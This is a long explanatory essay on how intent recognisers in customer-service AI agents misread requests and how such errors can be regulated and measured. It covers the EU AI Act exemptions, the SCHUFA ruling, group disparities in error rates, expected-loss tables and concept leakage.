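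The bank-card assistant has exactly one intent for each action, which makes the reply harder to defend. A developer could rename "card is lost" as "block the card" and "close my account" as "close the account", and the program would run exactly as before. The core would then only carry out the recogniser's instructions. The remaining difference is the standard people use to judge the labels. A label is a report if the developers chose the training examples according to what customers had asked for, but a decision that looks like a report if they chose them according to what the bank would like to do. With one intent per action, it may be impossible to tell from any single message which kind of recogniser the bank has.

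Suppose a bank's rules forbid closing the account of a customer who still owes it money, and such a customer asks to close hers. A recogniser trained to identify requests will output "close my account", and the core will refuse and give the reason. A recogniser trained on what clerks eventually did might output something else, because clerks never closed such accounts. Anyone comparing her message with that label would see that something was wrong. This is a practical reason to leave conditions and exceptions to the core, even when a neural network could learn them.

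Vague requests are the hardest case for the reply. A customer might write, "I can't find my card anywhere. It might be at my sister's." Blocking the card could leave her without one for a week, but leaving it active could let a thief use it. Two careful clerks who both understood her perfectly might still disagree about whether to count the card as lost. How sure the customer must be is a question of policy. If the bank has no rule for this, the recogniser's output settles the question in a way that nobody can read.

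The bank could add an intent called "card mislaid", with a rule that offers a temporary block. That would return this question to the readable part of the agent, but no list of intents will cover every vague message. The argument therefore holds only for some vague requests. The recogniser's role is peripheral when there is a fact about what the user asked for and the developers require the label to match it. When there is no such fact, choosing a label is part of deciding what to do, wherever it happens in the pipeline, so the same recogniser can be peripheral for one message and not for another.

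### How the EU's AI Act draws the line

Lawmakers have had to draw a similar line. Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, in eight areas that include employment, credit and public benefits. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Blocking a bank card isn't on the list, though assessing whether a person is creditworthy is. Article 6(3) exempts systems that would otherwise be on the list but don't materially influence the outcome of decisions. A system qualifies if it does at least one of the following:

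1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these conditions narrowly, using all three tests, and apply them to many examples. A preparatory task must meet a test of position, because it has to come before the assessment begins. A narrow procedural task must meet a test of function. It can take place during the assessment if it is limited to work such as turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting documents into categories or finding duplicates. The general condition concerns influence,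 but the word "materially" makes it far weaker than noninterference.

The Commission's examples cover most of the seven components:

| Task | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Converting speech or language | None given for conversion alone | Transcribing emergency calls; translating applications for benefits |
| Sorting requests | Classifying emergency calls by urgency | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for |
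| Finding information | Answering legal questions about one applicant's case | Listing the general legal provisions that apply |
| Checking or scoring people | Producing a person's credit score | Confirming a professional licence against a register |
| Narrowing down candidates | Ranking applicants for a shortlist | Organising CVs in a database that recruiters can search |

The emergency calls show that the Commission doesn't apply a strict influence test. A wrong street name in a transcript could send an ambulance to the wrong place, yet transcription isn't on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. Classifying calls by urgency is high-risk, even when a human call-taker decides whom to send, because the legislators explicitly included the classification of emergency calls in that list.

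The school applications are a more useful comparison, because a program that sorts them also puts messages into predefined categories. The difference seems to be that an applicant states which grade she is applying for, whereas a caller doesn't state an urgency level, so the program has to evaluate her situation. The European Commission makes the same distinction between recording and evaluating in other examples. A program that files visa documents in fixed folders can be exempt, but it loses the exemption if it labels documents "useful" or "less useful". A licence check that returns only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" is exempt too, because the output is factual and staff follow up any problem, even though a missing licence could easily end an application. The Commission's reading of the Act therefore gives some support to the argument that the intent recogniser reports facts.

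The position test has much less support. A system that shortlists job candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can override the list, because the Commission considers it enough that a system "appreciably influences" the process. A system that produces credit scores is also high-risk, but a separate system that uses the score to set the price of a loan isn't covered by the same entry, although it is closer to what the borrower pays. If one integrated system does both, it is high-risk.

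A designer also can't obtain the exemption by dividing a system into parts. If several AI systems work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, the European Commission treats them as one system, including when they form an AI agent. For example, a benefits office might put an opaque recogniser in front of readable, hand-written rules. The rules may not count as an AI system, since the Commission points out that the Act doesn't cover every automated decision-making system. The recogniser would then be the only AI system in the agent, but it still wouldn't be exempt if the output it fed to the rules materially influenced how the office handled an individual case.

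The outcome probably depends on what each label does. If the label "appeal" only sends a message to the appeals team, the recogniser resembles the programs that tell an office which body should assess an application, and the Commission places those outside the list. If the label "withdraw my claim" makes the core stop someone's payments, the recogniser's influence would be hard to call immaterial. The guidelines don't discuss an agent of this kind, so this is an inference from their examples.

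A system that profiles people loses the exemption, however narrow its task. Profiling means processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling. A recogniser that used only a claimant's request would probably keep the exemption, but one that also used her history to estimate whether she was telling the truth would lose it.

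Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify, but they must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can penalise a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the requirements. The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The draft includes the new dates and keeps the same four conditions, but the Commission can add to or modify the conditions without a new law.

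### When a credit score is itself a decision

The EU Court of Justice had already faced a similar question under data protection law. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA outlined how its scoring worked but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

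The case, C-634/21, concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023 the Court ruled that producing the score is itself such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

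The Court was worried that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection. The applicant couldn't then get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would say that it had decided nothing, or from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Because of how the bank used the score, SCHUFA's role wasn't peripheral, even though SCHUFA was a separate company and acted before the bank did.

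A readable core draws on its intent label as strongly as possible, because it always applies the corresponding rule. But not every label is a decision in the Court's sense. SCHUFA's score was a prediction about a person, whereas a label is normally a claim about what someone has just requested, which that person can correct in a sentence if the agent says how it understood the request. Many labels also lead only to something minor, such as a message about a delivery. If one organisation runs the whole agent without human involvement, a court may not need to ask which component decided, because the final action is already an automated decision.

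The gap that worried the Court can still occur within a single agent. If the benefits office stops a claimant's payments because the recogniser labelled her message "withdraw my claim", the office can show her the rule it applied and the record it changed, but nobody there can tell her why her message was given that label.

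## How a misread request changes the decision, and how to measure it

The benefits office has to compare its recogniser's labels with what people wrote to find out how often the recogniser wrongly outputs a label such as "withdraw my claim", and which people this affects. It also has to work out how each error affects the decision, because a misreading might delay a claimant by only a minute or leave her without money for rent.

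### Ways to misread a request

The simplest error is to take one listed intent for another, as when the bank-card assistant blocks a card that is merely late.

An out-of-scope request matches none of the listed intents. For example, a customer might ask the assistant to raise her credit limit, which isn't one of its three tasks. Unless the recogniser can output "none of these", it will pick whichever intent scores highest, and the core will act on it. Rodrigues and Vas (2026) created an extreme case in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* by training a recogniser on 75 intents and giving it requests for 75 others. It got every one wrong, because it could only output labels it had learned.

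A recogniser can also get the intent right and a slot wrong. If a customer with two cards reports one lost and the assistant blocks the other, she is left without a usable card, and a thief may still be able to use the lost one. Slot errors add to intent errors. To take invented figures, a recogniser that gets 97% of intents right and, independently, 95% of slots right will get only about 92% of requests completely right.

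All of these errors can affect some groups more often than others, such as speakers of a particular dialect or people who learned English as a second language. An average error rate does not show these differences.

### Error rates for intents and out-of-scope requests

Rodrigues and Vas tested several recognisers on two public collections of requests. ATIS contains questions about flights. CLINC150, which Larson and colleagues released in 2019, covers 150 intents in ten domains and adds requests that match none of them. The recognisers included a readable linear classifier and RoBERTa, a fairly small neural network, both trained on thousands of labelled requests. Rodrigues and Vas also tested an LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, which received the list of intents but no examples.

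| Recogniser | ATIS: accuracy | CLINC150: accuracy on listed intents | CLINC150: share of out-of-scope requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 95.2% | 90.7% | 36.4% |
| RoBERTa | 95.9% | 96.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.1% | 89.2% | 85.6% |

The linear classifier did surprisingly well, scoring within a percentage point of RoBERTa on ATIS and slightly ahead of Claude on the listed intents of CLINC150. Rudin's weaker regulation would make a bank publish this kind of comparison, and on a narrow task like ATIS, the results would give it little reason to use a black box. The classifier handled out-of-scope requests poorly, assigning almost two thirds of them to listed intents.

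A few ATIS labels combine two intents, such as a flight and its fare, and Claude often made errors by returning plausible combinations that weren't on the list of labels. A core that looks up its rule by the exact label would still fail on these answers.

ATIS accuracy also depends heavily on one intent. About 71% of the test requests are plain flight requests, so a program that always answered "flight" would get that score. When Rodrigues and Vas scored each intent separately and gave all intents equal weight, RoBERTa got 63.1 out of 100 and Claude 42.4. Both systems were evidently much worse at rare intents. This matters to a bank because few customers ask to close an account, but closing one by mistake is serious.

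Whether RoBERTa or Claude is safer depends on what share of requests are out of scope. A recogniser can do harm by giving a listed request the wrong intent or by assigning a listed intent to an out-of-scope request. Wrongly answering "none of these" is usually a milder error, since the core then takes no action. The published scores imply that RoBERTa gave the wrong intent to about 3.8% of listed requests and Claude to about 7.3%, while RoBERTa assigned a listed intent to 41.9% of out-of-scope requests and Claude to 14.4%. If 5% of a bank's messages were out of scope, RoBERTa would cause about 570 wrong actions per 10,000 messages and Claude about 760. At 20%, RoBERTa would cause about 1,140 and Claude about 870. They would cause the same number at roughly 11%, so a bank would need to know its own share before choosing.

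These figures come from a single small LLM, and Rodrigues works for a company that runs a voice platform, though the study reports the LLM's failures prominently. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found the opposite pattern. LLMs were best at recognizing listed intents, and smaller networks from the same family as RoBERTa were best at detecting out-of-scope requests. The LLMs detected out-of-scope requests better with fewer intents to choose from. Conversations among several people differ a lot from single requests to an assistant, so the two results don't contradict each other, but it would be unwise to assume that either kind of model is generally better at detecting requests it can't handle.

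### Errors that fall more often on some groups

The usual measure of how well a voice agent turns speech into text is

word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words actually spoken.

Word error rate measures how accurately a system transcribes a group's speech, but only indirectly how often the system will act wrongly on what they say. If a customer says "I haven't lost my card" and the transcript reads "I have lost my card", one word in five is wrong, so the word error rate is 20%. The transcript "I haven't lost the card" has the same error rate but does no harm.

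In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues reported average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers across five commercial speech recognition systems. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) quotes their finding that the gap was equally large when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests the cause is pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) also traced errors to pronunciation, using lists of single words, but they had only 16 speakers and tested systems from 2022.

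More recent systems make far fewer errors, but the gap hasn't gone away. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine speech recognisers. To compare ethnic groups they used recordings of people in the United States reading the same set of sentences, and to compare accents they used a separate crowd-sourced collection. Four of the nine show the range of results:

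| Speech recogniser | White speakers | Black speakers | Canadian accent | Indian accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 11.8% | 25.2% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 3.6% | 19.0% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.3% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 7.8% |

Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group on all nine systems, though for Whisper-large-v3 the difference from white speakers was too small to be statistically clear. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers, but it was still three times its rate for white speakers. Wav2Vec2-large had the smallest ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates, but only because its error rate was high for every group. Ginjala and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting each group's error rate as well as the ratio.

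Whisper-large-v3 did worse on Indian accents than a Whisper model with a sixth as many parameters. About half of its errors were inserted words. Many were repeated phrases, which a clerk would notice at once, but some were fluent English that changed the meaning. In one case the speaker read out a phrase about growing sea monkeys, and the transcript had "go and see what happens", which a clerk who saw only the transcript would have no reason to doubt.

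Second-language speakers face a related problem. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, scored how far each speaker's first language is from English and compared this with the error rates of four open speech recognisers. Errors rose with distance in all four once the analysis allowed for differences between the collections of recordings. Distance explained from 1% to 56% of the variation, depending on the recordings and the recogniser.

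The pattern was reversed in Fair-Speech, the collection of recordings that Ginjala and colleagues used to study ethnicity. There, native English speakers had more errors than many people who had learned English later. Ginjala and colleagues explain that the native speakers were disproportionately Black or Native American. Cheng and colleagues add that the second-language speakers all lived in the United States and may have sounded much like native speakers. Four listeners who tried to tell the two groups apart were right only 58.8% of the time. A bank that compared its customers only by first language could find a reassuring result that was due to ethnicity.

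Not every transcription error leads to a wrong intent. Rodrigues and Vas had a synthetic voice speak 120 requests, added noise, and passed the transcripts to two intent recognisers, a linear classifier and Claude. At the loudest noise level, more than a quarter of the words were wrong, and accuracy fell from 92.5% to 80.0% for the linear classifier and from 98.3% to 92.5% for Claude. An LLM can often work out a request from a damaged transcript, which is a good reason to use one at this stage. However, the test used only one synthetic voice, so it doesn't show whether the benefit is the same for every accent.

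The gap also appears in typed requests. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people type to a customer-service agent based on GPT-4o. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. Differences between young adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were not statistically significant. GPT-4o is an old model, and it both read the requests and chose the actions, so the results don't show how many failures began with a misreading.

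Voice also makes the whole task harder. In *τ-Voice* (2026), GPT-5 completed 85% of customer-service tasks by text, while voice agents completed 31–51% in clean audio and 26–38% in realistic conditions. The accents that caused trouble differed between providers, so a bank can't rely on another company's results for each accent group.

### A correct explanation of a wrong decision

When the customer said she had "lost track" of when her card should arrive, the assistant blocked the card. If she asks why, the assistant might reply, "You reported your card lost, and our policy is to block lost cards."

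The bank has that policy, and the core followed it. Only the claim that she reported a lost card is false, and the core can't check this because it never receives her message. The log doesn't reveal the error either, because it contains only an intent, the matching rule, the right customer record and the action the rule requires. An auditor could read a thousand such logs without finding a broken rule, even if the recogniser had misread fifty of the messages.

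Reading the steps exposed the mistake in the procedure for France's second largest city because the mistake was in the steps. A misread request can't be caught this way, because the steps themselves are fine. The bank needs to put the customer's own words next to the label in both the log and the reply. The customer would immediately see the error in a reply such as "You wrote that you had lost track of when your new card should arrive. We took this to mean that your card is lost."

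Worse, a clear explanation might make people less likely to look for errors. A clerk who sees a sensible rule correctly applied might consider the case settled. Experiments can help determine whether people behave this way.

### Whether people notice a clear model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a simple linear model. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while for others the model was a black box. In most of the experiments, the model used two facts about each apartment for some participants and eight for others. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

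People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at predicting its output. They were no more likely than others to follow it on ordinary apartments, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The test of whether people notice mistakes used a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. The model priced it far too high because it added the full amount for each bathroom. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's weights corrected the error less than people who saw a black box. A second experiment with typical US prices gave the same result.

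The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the fourth, it returned when people saw the unusual apartment without a warning, and essentially disappeared when a message warned them about the odd combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people had so much to look at when they saw the weights that they overlooked what was strange about the apartment.

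A table of weights is harder to take in than "block lost cards", and the participants were laypeople, not trained clerks. The mistake in the experiments was in the model, whereas a misreading happens before the core starts. The experiments therefore undermine the assumption that clerks will catch misread requests because the core is readable, but they don't show that a readable core makes clerks worse at catching them. If the results carry over, the bank should ask reviewers to read each message and choose an intent before they see the recogniser's label.

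Readability did help the researchers, who could see the large weight on bathrooms and so knew which apartment the model would get wrong. This supports the earlier argument that people can look for a readable program's mistakes before anyone uses it. Readability helps a tester who looks for bad cases more than a clerk who processes cases one after another.

### What each misreading costs

A confusion matrix shows, for each true intent, how often the recogniser outputs each intent. It treats all errors alike, so a bank that wants to know how much harm they do must also assign a loss to each. The expected loss per request is

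expected loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ *P*(*i*) × *P*(*j* | *i*) × *L*(*i*, *j*),

where *P*(*i*) is the share of requests whose true intent is *i*, *P*(*j* | *i*) is the probability that the recogniser outputs *j* when the true intent is *i*, and *L*(*i*, *j*) is the loss when it does. The loss is zero when *i* and *j* are the same. It is also zero when both labels lead to the same action, as with "lost" and "stolen".

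Suppose 70% of the bank's customers ask about a card that hasn't arrived, 25% report a lost card and 5% want to close their account. All the figures in this example are invented.

| True intent | Recognised as | Probability, given the true intent | Share of all requests | Loss per error | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not arrived | Lost | 0.025 | 1.75% | 10 | 0.175 |
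| Not arrived | Close | 0.005 | 0.35% | 200 | 0.70 |
| Lost | Not arrived | 0.03 | 0.75% | 300 | 2.25 |
| Lost | Close | 0.01 | 0.25% | 200 | 0.50 |
| Close | Not arrived | 0.02 | 0.10% | 5 | 0.005 |
| Close | Lost | 0.02 | 0.10% | 10 | 0.01 |
| **Total** | | | **3.30%** | | **3.64** |

The recogniser is 96.7% accurate, and the expected loss is 3.64 per request. Lost cards that the recogniser classifies as late account for 2.25 of this loss, or 62%, although these errors affect only 0.75% of requests. They are so harmful because the assistant sends a delivery status and leaves the card active for whoever finds it. The most common error, blocking a card that is merely late, accounts for more than half of all mistakes but less than 5% of the loss.

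A less accurate recogniser could therefore be better. Suppose the developers make it output "lost" more readily, so that it misses 1% of lost cards instead of 3% but wrongly blocks 5% of late cards instead of 2.5%. Accuracy falls to about 95.5%, so a bank that chose its recogniser by accuracy would reject the change, even though expected loss also falls, to about 2.3.

The average can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose the recogniser mistakes lost cards for late ones 9% of the time for a fifth of the bank's customers and 1.5% of the time for everyone else, with everything else equal. The overall rate is still 3% and the expected loss is still 3.64, but the expected loss is 8.14 for the smaller group and about 2.5 for the rest. This gap is hard to see from accuracy, which is 95.2% for the smaller group and 97.1% for the rest.

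The bank can estimate the shares and probabilities by having people label a sample of real messages, but rare intents require a large sample. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain about 250 reports of lost cards, of which the recogniser would misread seven or eight on average. By chance, the count could easily be as low as three or as high as twelve, so the estimated contribution of this error could range from 0.9 to 3.6. A better method is to label several thousand messages about lost cards and several thousand about closing accounts, estimate each row of the confusion matrix separately, and weight the rows by how common the intents are.

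The formula can also cover the other errors. Out-of-scope requests need their own row because people send them even though the assistant has no rule for them. To include slots, the bank can treat each combination of intent and card as a separate label.

The losses are harder to settle because they depend on whose costs the bank counts. If it made customers pay for most fraud and counted only its own costs, it might put the loss from a missed lost card at 30 instead of 300. The expected loss would then fall to about 1.6, but no customer would be better off. The bank should therefore publish its assumed losses with the result and check whether other plausible values would change its choice of recogniser.

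### Changing the request or the label

A confusion matrix describes the messages in the sample. Testers can find out what makes the recogniser go wrong, and what the core would then do, by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the agent on copies of customer records.

To test by rewording, testers start with a message whose intent is clear, such as "My card is lost," and write versions that are more indirect, contain typing mistakes or use the grammar of a particular dialect. Other people check that each version still means the same. The testers then run every version and count how often the label changes and how often the action changes. *Lost in the Request* (2026) applied this idea to agents that handle email and found that dialect variation reduced performance on all three of its benchmarks. The losses for indirect wording and dialect remained even when the agent had retrieved the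 right evidence, so better search would not have removed them. The dialect versions contained as many dialect features as possible, so they represent a deliberate worst case rather than an estimate of what most speakers would experience.

Rewording a request can't reveal a mistake that the recogniser makes consistently. If it labels every version "close my account", it gets a perfect score even if that label is wrong. Testers should therefore also make small changes that alter the meaning, such as "have" to "haven't", and check that the label changes too.

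Testers can measure how a misread request changes the core's action by replacing the recogniser's output. For each customer record in a sample, they run the core once with each of the three labels and note the action. A sample of 1,000 records takes 3,000 runs, which a rule-based core can finish in moments. The results show where a wrong label does harm. If the core has a rule against closing accounts with open disputes, for example, a wrong "close my account" label can't close a disputed account, and the bank can assign that error a smaller loss. Testers can't run this test on a single-LLM agent because it has no intent label to replace. The test shows what each error would do, but not how often it happens. It also stops after one action, although a customer who gets the wrong reply may write back and correct it.

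Fault injection can measure some of what happens after a request is misread. Testers feed the running system errors, such as wrong labels, missing slots or noisy audio, at a chosen rate and watch whether anything later catches them. If the bank sends a text message whenever it blocks a card, testers playing customers can show how many people respond and how long the bank takes to unblock the card. Rodrigues and Vas injected faults at an earlier stage by adding noise to synthetic speech. Ginjala and colleagues injected faults into real recordings, and their results show why the type of fault matters. When they inserted a silence a quarter as long as the recording, the smallest Whisper model's errors more than quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian ones. People often pause on the phone, so a test with clean recordings would have missed a serious problem.

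Randomly injected errors are independent, whereas real errors are often related. If the system misunderstands one caller in ten at random, asking callers to repeat themselves leaves only one in a hundred misunderstood both times. But if it misunderstands a caller because of her accent, it will probably misunderstand her second attempt too. Random fault injection can therefore make a safeguard look much more effective than it will be for the callers the system misunderstands most often.

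### Comparing outcomes and tracing indirect influence

The bank can find out whom the errors affect by giving people from different groups the same tasks and comparing what the agent does for them. Seshadri and colleagues gave each participant four of 18 tasks, chosen at random but balanced for difficulty. They adjusted for age, education and experience with AI when they compared dialects. The bank could use the same design and record the loss from each wrong action as well as whether the task succeeded.

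Using LLMs to play the customers would be much cheaper, but it would make the test less reliable for the groups that most need it. Seshadri and colleagues compared the agent's success with simulated users to its success with real ones at each level of difficulty. The average difference was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A comparison that uses real people also has limits. It can cover only the groups that the testers thought to recruit, gives uncertain results for small groups, and doesn't show why the outcomes differ.

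One possible reason is that a component uses a characteristic it never receives directly. Lenders in segregated cities have made racially unequal decisions this way by using postcodes. If an auditor removes race from the data, the decisions remain unequal because postcodes still indicate race. If the auditor removes postcodes too, the model loses any other information about the loan that they provided.

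Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, propose a more careful method. They alter the other features just enough that nobody can predict the characteristic from them, run the unchanged model on the altered data, and see how much its accuracy falls:

indirect influence of *i* = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the data with *i* obscured.

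Suppose the neural network that scores lost-card reports for fraud never receives a customer's nationality but does receive how long she has lived at her address, which tends to be shorter for recent immigrants. To measure nationality's indirect influence, the auditor splits customers into two nationality groups and ranks the people in each by time at their address. If the middle person in one group has been there for 12 months and the middle person in the other for 60, the auditor changes both values to 36 months, and does the same at every other rank. The order within each group stays the same, so most of the useful information survives, but time at the address no longer reveals nationality. The auditor repeats this for the other features. If the network's accuracy then falls from 90% to 84%, nationality had an indirect influence of six percentage points (invented figures).

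The method doesn't require access to the network's internals, but it does require each customer's nationality, which the bank may not have. Because it alters one feature at a time, combinations of features may still reveal nationality, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge. It also measures influence by the change in accuracy, so if nationality changed which customers the network wrongly suspected but not how many, the measured influence would be zero.

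The method is even harder to apply to an intent recogniser, because a message isn't a row of separate numbers, and nobody can move a sentence halfway towards another dialect and be sure its meaning hasn't changed. Rewording messages is a more practical way to test the recogniser itself.

### Finding the component to blame

A wrong action can start with an error in the transcript, the intent, a slot, a customer record or a rule. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) introduces a way to find which component to improve. People correct one component's output by hand, the rest of the system runs on the corrected version, and other people judge the result.

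They tried it on an image-captioning system. One component lists the objects and activities in the image, a second turns the list into possible captions, and a third picks the best one. People judged 57.8% of the original captions satisfactory.

| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| The list of objects and activities | 68.0% |
| The possible captions | 59.3% |
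| The choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the final choice helped more than correcting the first component, which the system's designers had expected to help most. Some corrections made captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the first component wrongly listed a computer. When people removed the computer from the list, the second component treated a bear with glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person instead. Correcting only the activities reduced the overall share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%.

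The bank could correct the transcript first and rerun everything after it, then correct the intent, then the slots, and compare the expected loss each time. If a perfect transcript removes most of the loss, the bank would gain little from a better intent recogniser. The bank should also test corrections in combination, because a later component may compensate for an earlier one's regular errors, so correcting those errors could increase the loss.

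The corrections cost little. Nushi and colleagues spent $1,850 on their most expensive set, which covered 1,000 images. A bigger limitation is that people simulate a perfect component, which the bank may be unable to build. The method also assumes that people can agree on the correct output. They can for "I haven't lost my card", but not for the customer who can't find her card and thinks it might be at her sister's. If clerks settle her intent by majority vote, they are making the bank's policy on mislaid cards, and the test will count it as an error when the recogniser doesn't follow that unwritten policy.

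## Why readable labels can carry hidden or wrong meanings

A recogniser's label can look right but carry information beyond what its name describes, or stand for something else entirely. Comparing the labels with clerks' judgements shows how often they are wrong, but doesn't reveal these problems. Either one can leave an agent's accuracy unchanged or even raise it. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, some of which have the same structure as the bank-card assistant.

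### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied systems with two parts. A black box *g* maps an input *x*, such as a knee x-ray, to a short list of named concepts, such as "bone spur" and "narrow joint space". A second and usually simpler model *f* maps the concepts to an answer, such as how severe the patient's arthritis is. The prediction is

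*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)),

so everything that *f* receives about the x-ray has to pass through the concepts. The bank-card assistant fits this description, with the recogniser as *g*, the intent as the concept and three hand-written rules as *f*.

Developers can train the two parts in three ways:

- **Independent training** teaches *g* to predict concepts that people have marked in the training examples, and separately teaches *f* to get from those human markings to the answer.
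- **Sequential training** teaches *g* in the same way, then teaches *f* using the concepts that *g* predicts, mistakes included.
- **Joint training** adjusts both parts at once to minimise (error in the answers) + *λ* × (error in the concepts). A small *λ* lets training bend the concepts towards whatever gets the answers right.

Koh and colleagues compared these methods with an ordinary black box on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts. The other was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

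| Training | Arthritis: typical error in grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary black box | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Predicting through the concepts did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. It can also protect against false clues. When Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own type of background in training and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test, the black box got 62.7% of species wrong, while the concept bottleneck models got 48–50% wrong.

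A person can also correct a concept and see how the answer changes. Replacing two of the ten x-ray concepts with a radiologist's values reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a jointly trained model with a very small *λ*, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the answers slightly worse. That would be very odd if the number for "bone spur" meant only how likely a bone spur was, so *f* had evidently learned to use it for something else.

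### Information that leaks through a concept

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines leakage as extra information about the input that a model encodes in its concepts during training and then uses for its answers. The more a model leaks, the less its concepts explain. One natural way to express the amount, in the notation of information theory, is

leakage = *I*(*ĉ*; *y* | *c*),

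which is how much the predicted concepts *ĉ* reveal about the answer *y* to someone who already knows the true concepts *c*. If the predictions carried only their official meaning, this would be zero.

Joint training was the first suspected cause. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined the same x-ray and bird tasks with a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to an output. According to the summary in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021), the predicted concepts contained more information than the concepts themselves, because joint training rewards *g* for passing on anything that helps with the answer. The suggested remedy was to train *g* independently of the final task.

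Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a network's outputs can carry information that their labels don't describe. They trained a network to give the probability that a picture of a handwritten digit showed a four and the probability that it showed a five. None of the pictures showed either digit, so the correct answer was always no. They then froze the network and trained a second one to tell from those two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. Since the correct answers never varied, the second network should have done no better than chance, but it was right 69% of the time.

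This was possible because the probability that a picture is a four depends on how closely it resembles one. A nine might look fairly similar and a zero not at all, so the probability carries some information about the shape of every digit, and the second network learned to use that information. The first network passed it on even though its training did not reward it for doing so.

Hidden information can make imperfect concepts more useful than perfect ones. In an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues on artificial data, a model given the true concepts was 74.5% accurate. Accuracy rose to 95.9% when the model instead received scores from a network that identified the concepts correctly 87.0% of the time. It dropped to 89.5% when those scores were squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. Someone designing a recogniser may not expect the scaling of its scores to affect how much its labels reveal.

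They also tried concepts with no meaning at all. Each one divided the pictures of digits in two along an arbitrary line, and the task was again to tell odd from even:

| Number of meaningless concepts | Accuracy from yes/no labels | Accuracy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The difference between the two columns is a simple measure of leakage, and it grows with the number of concepts. The yes/no column also rises, because a hundred labels together describe the picture quite well, even though each one conveys only which side of a line the picture is on. Passing on plain labels instead of probabilities therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, especially when there are many labels. One label from a list of three conveys far less, and developers can calculate the maximum it could convey.

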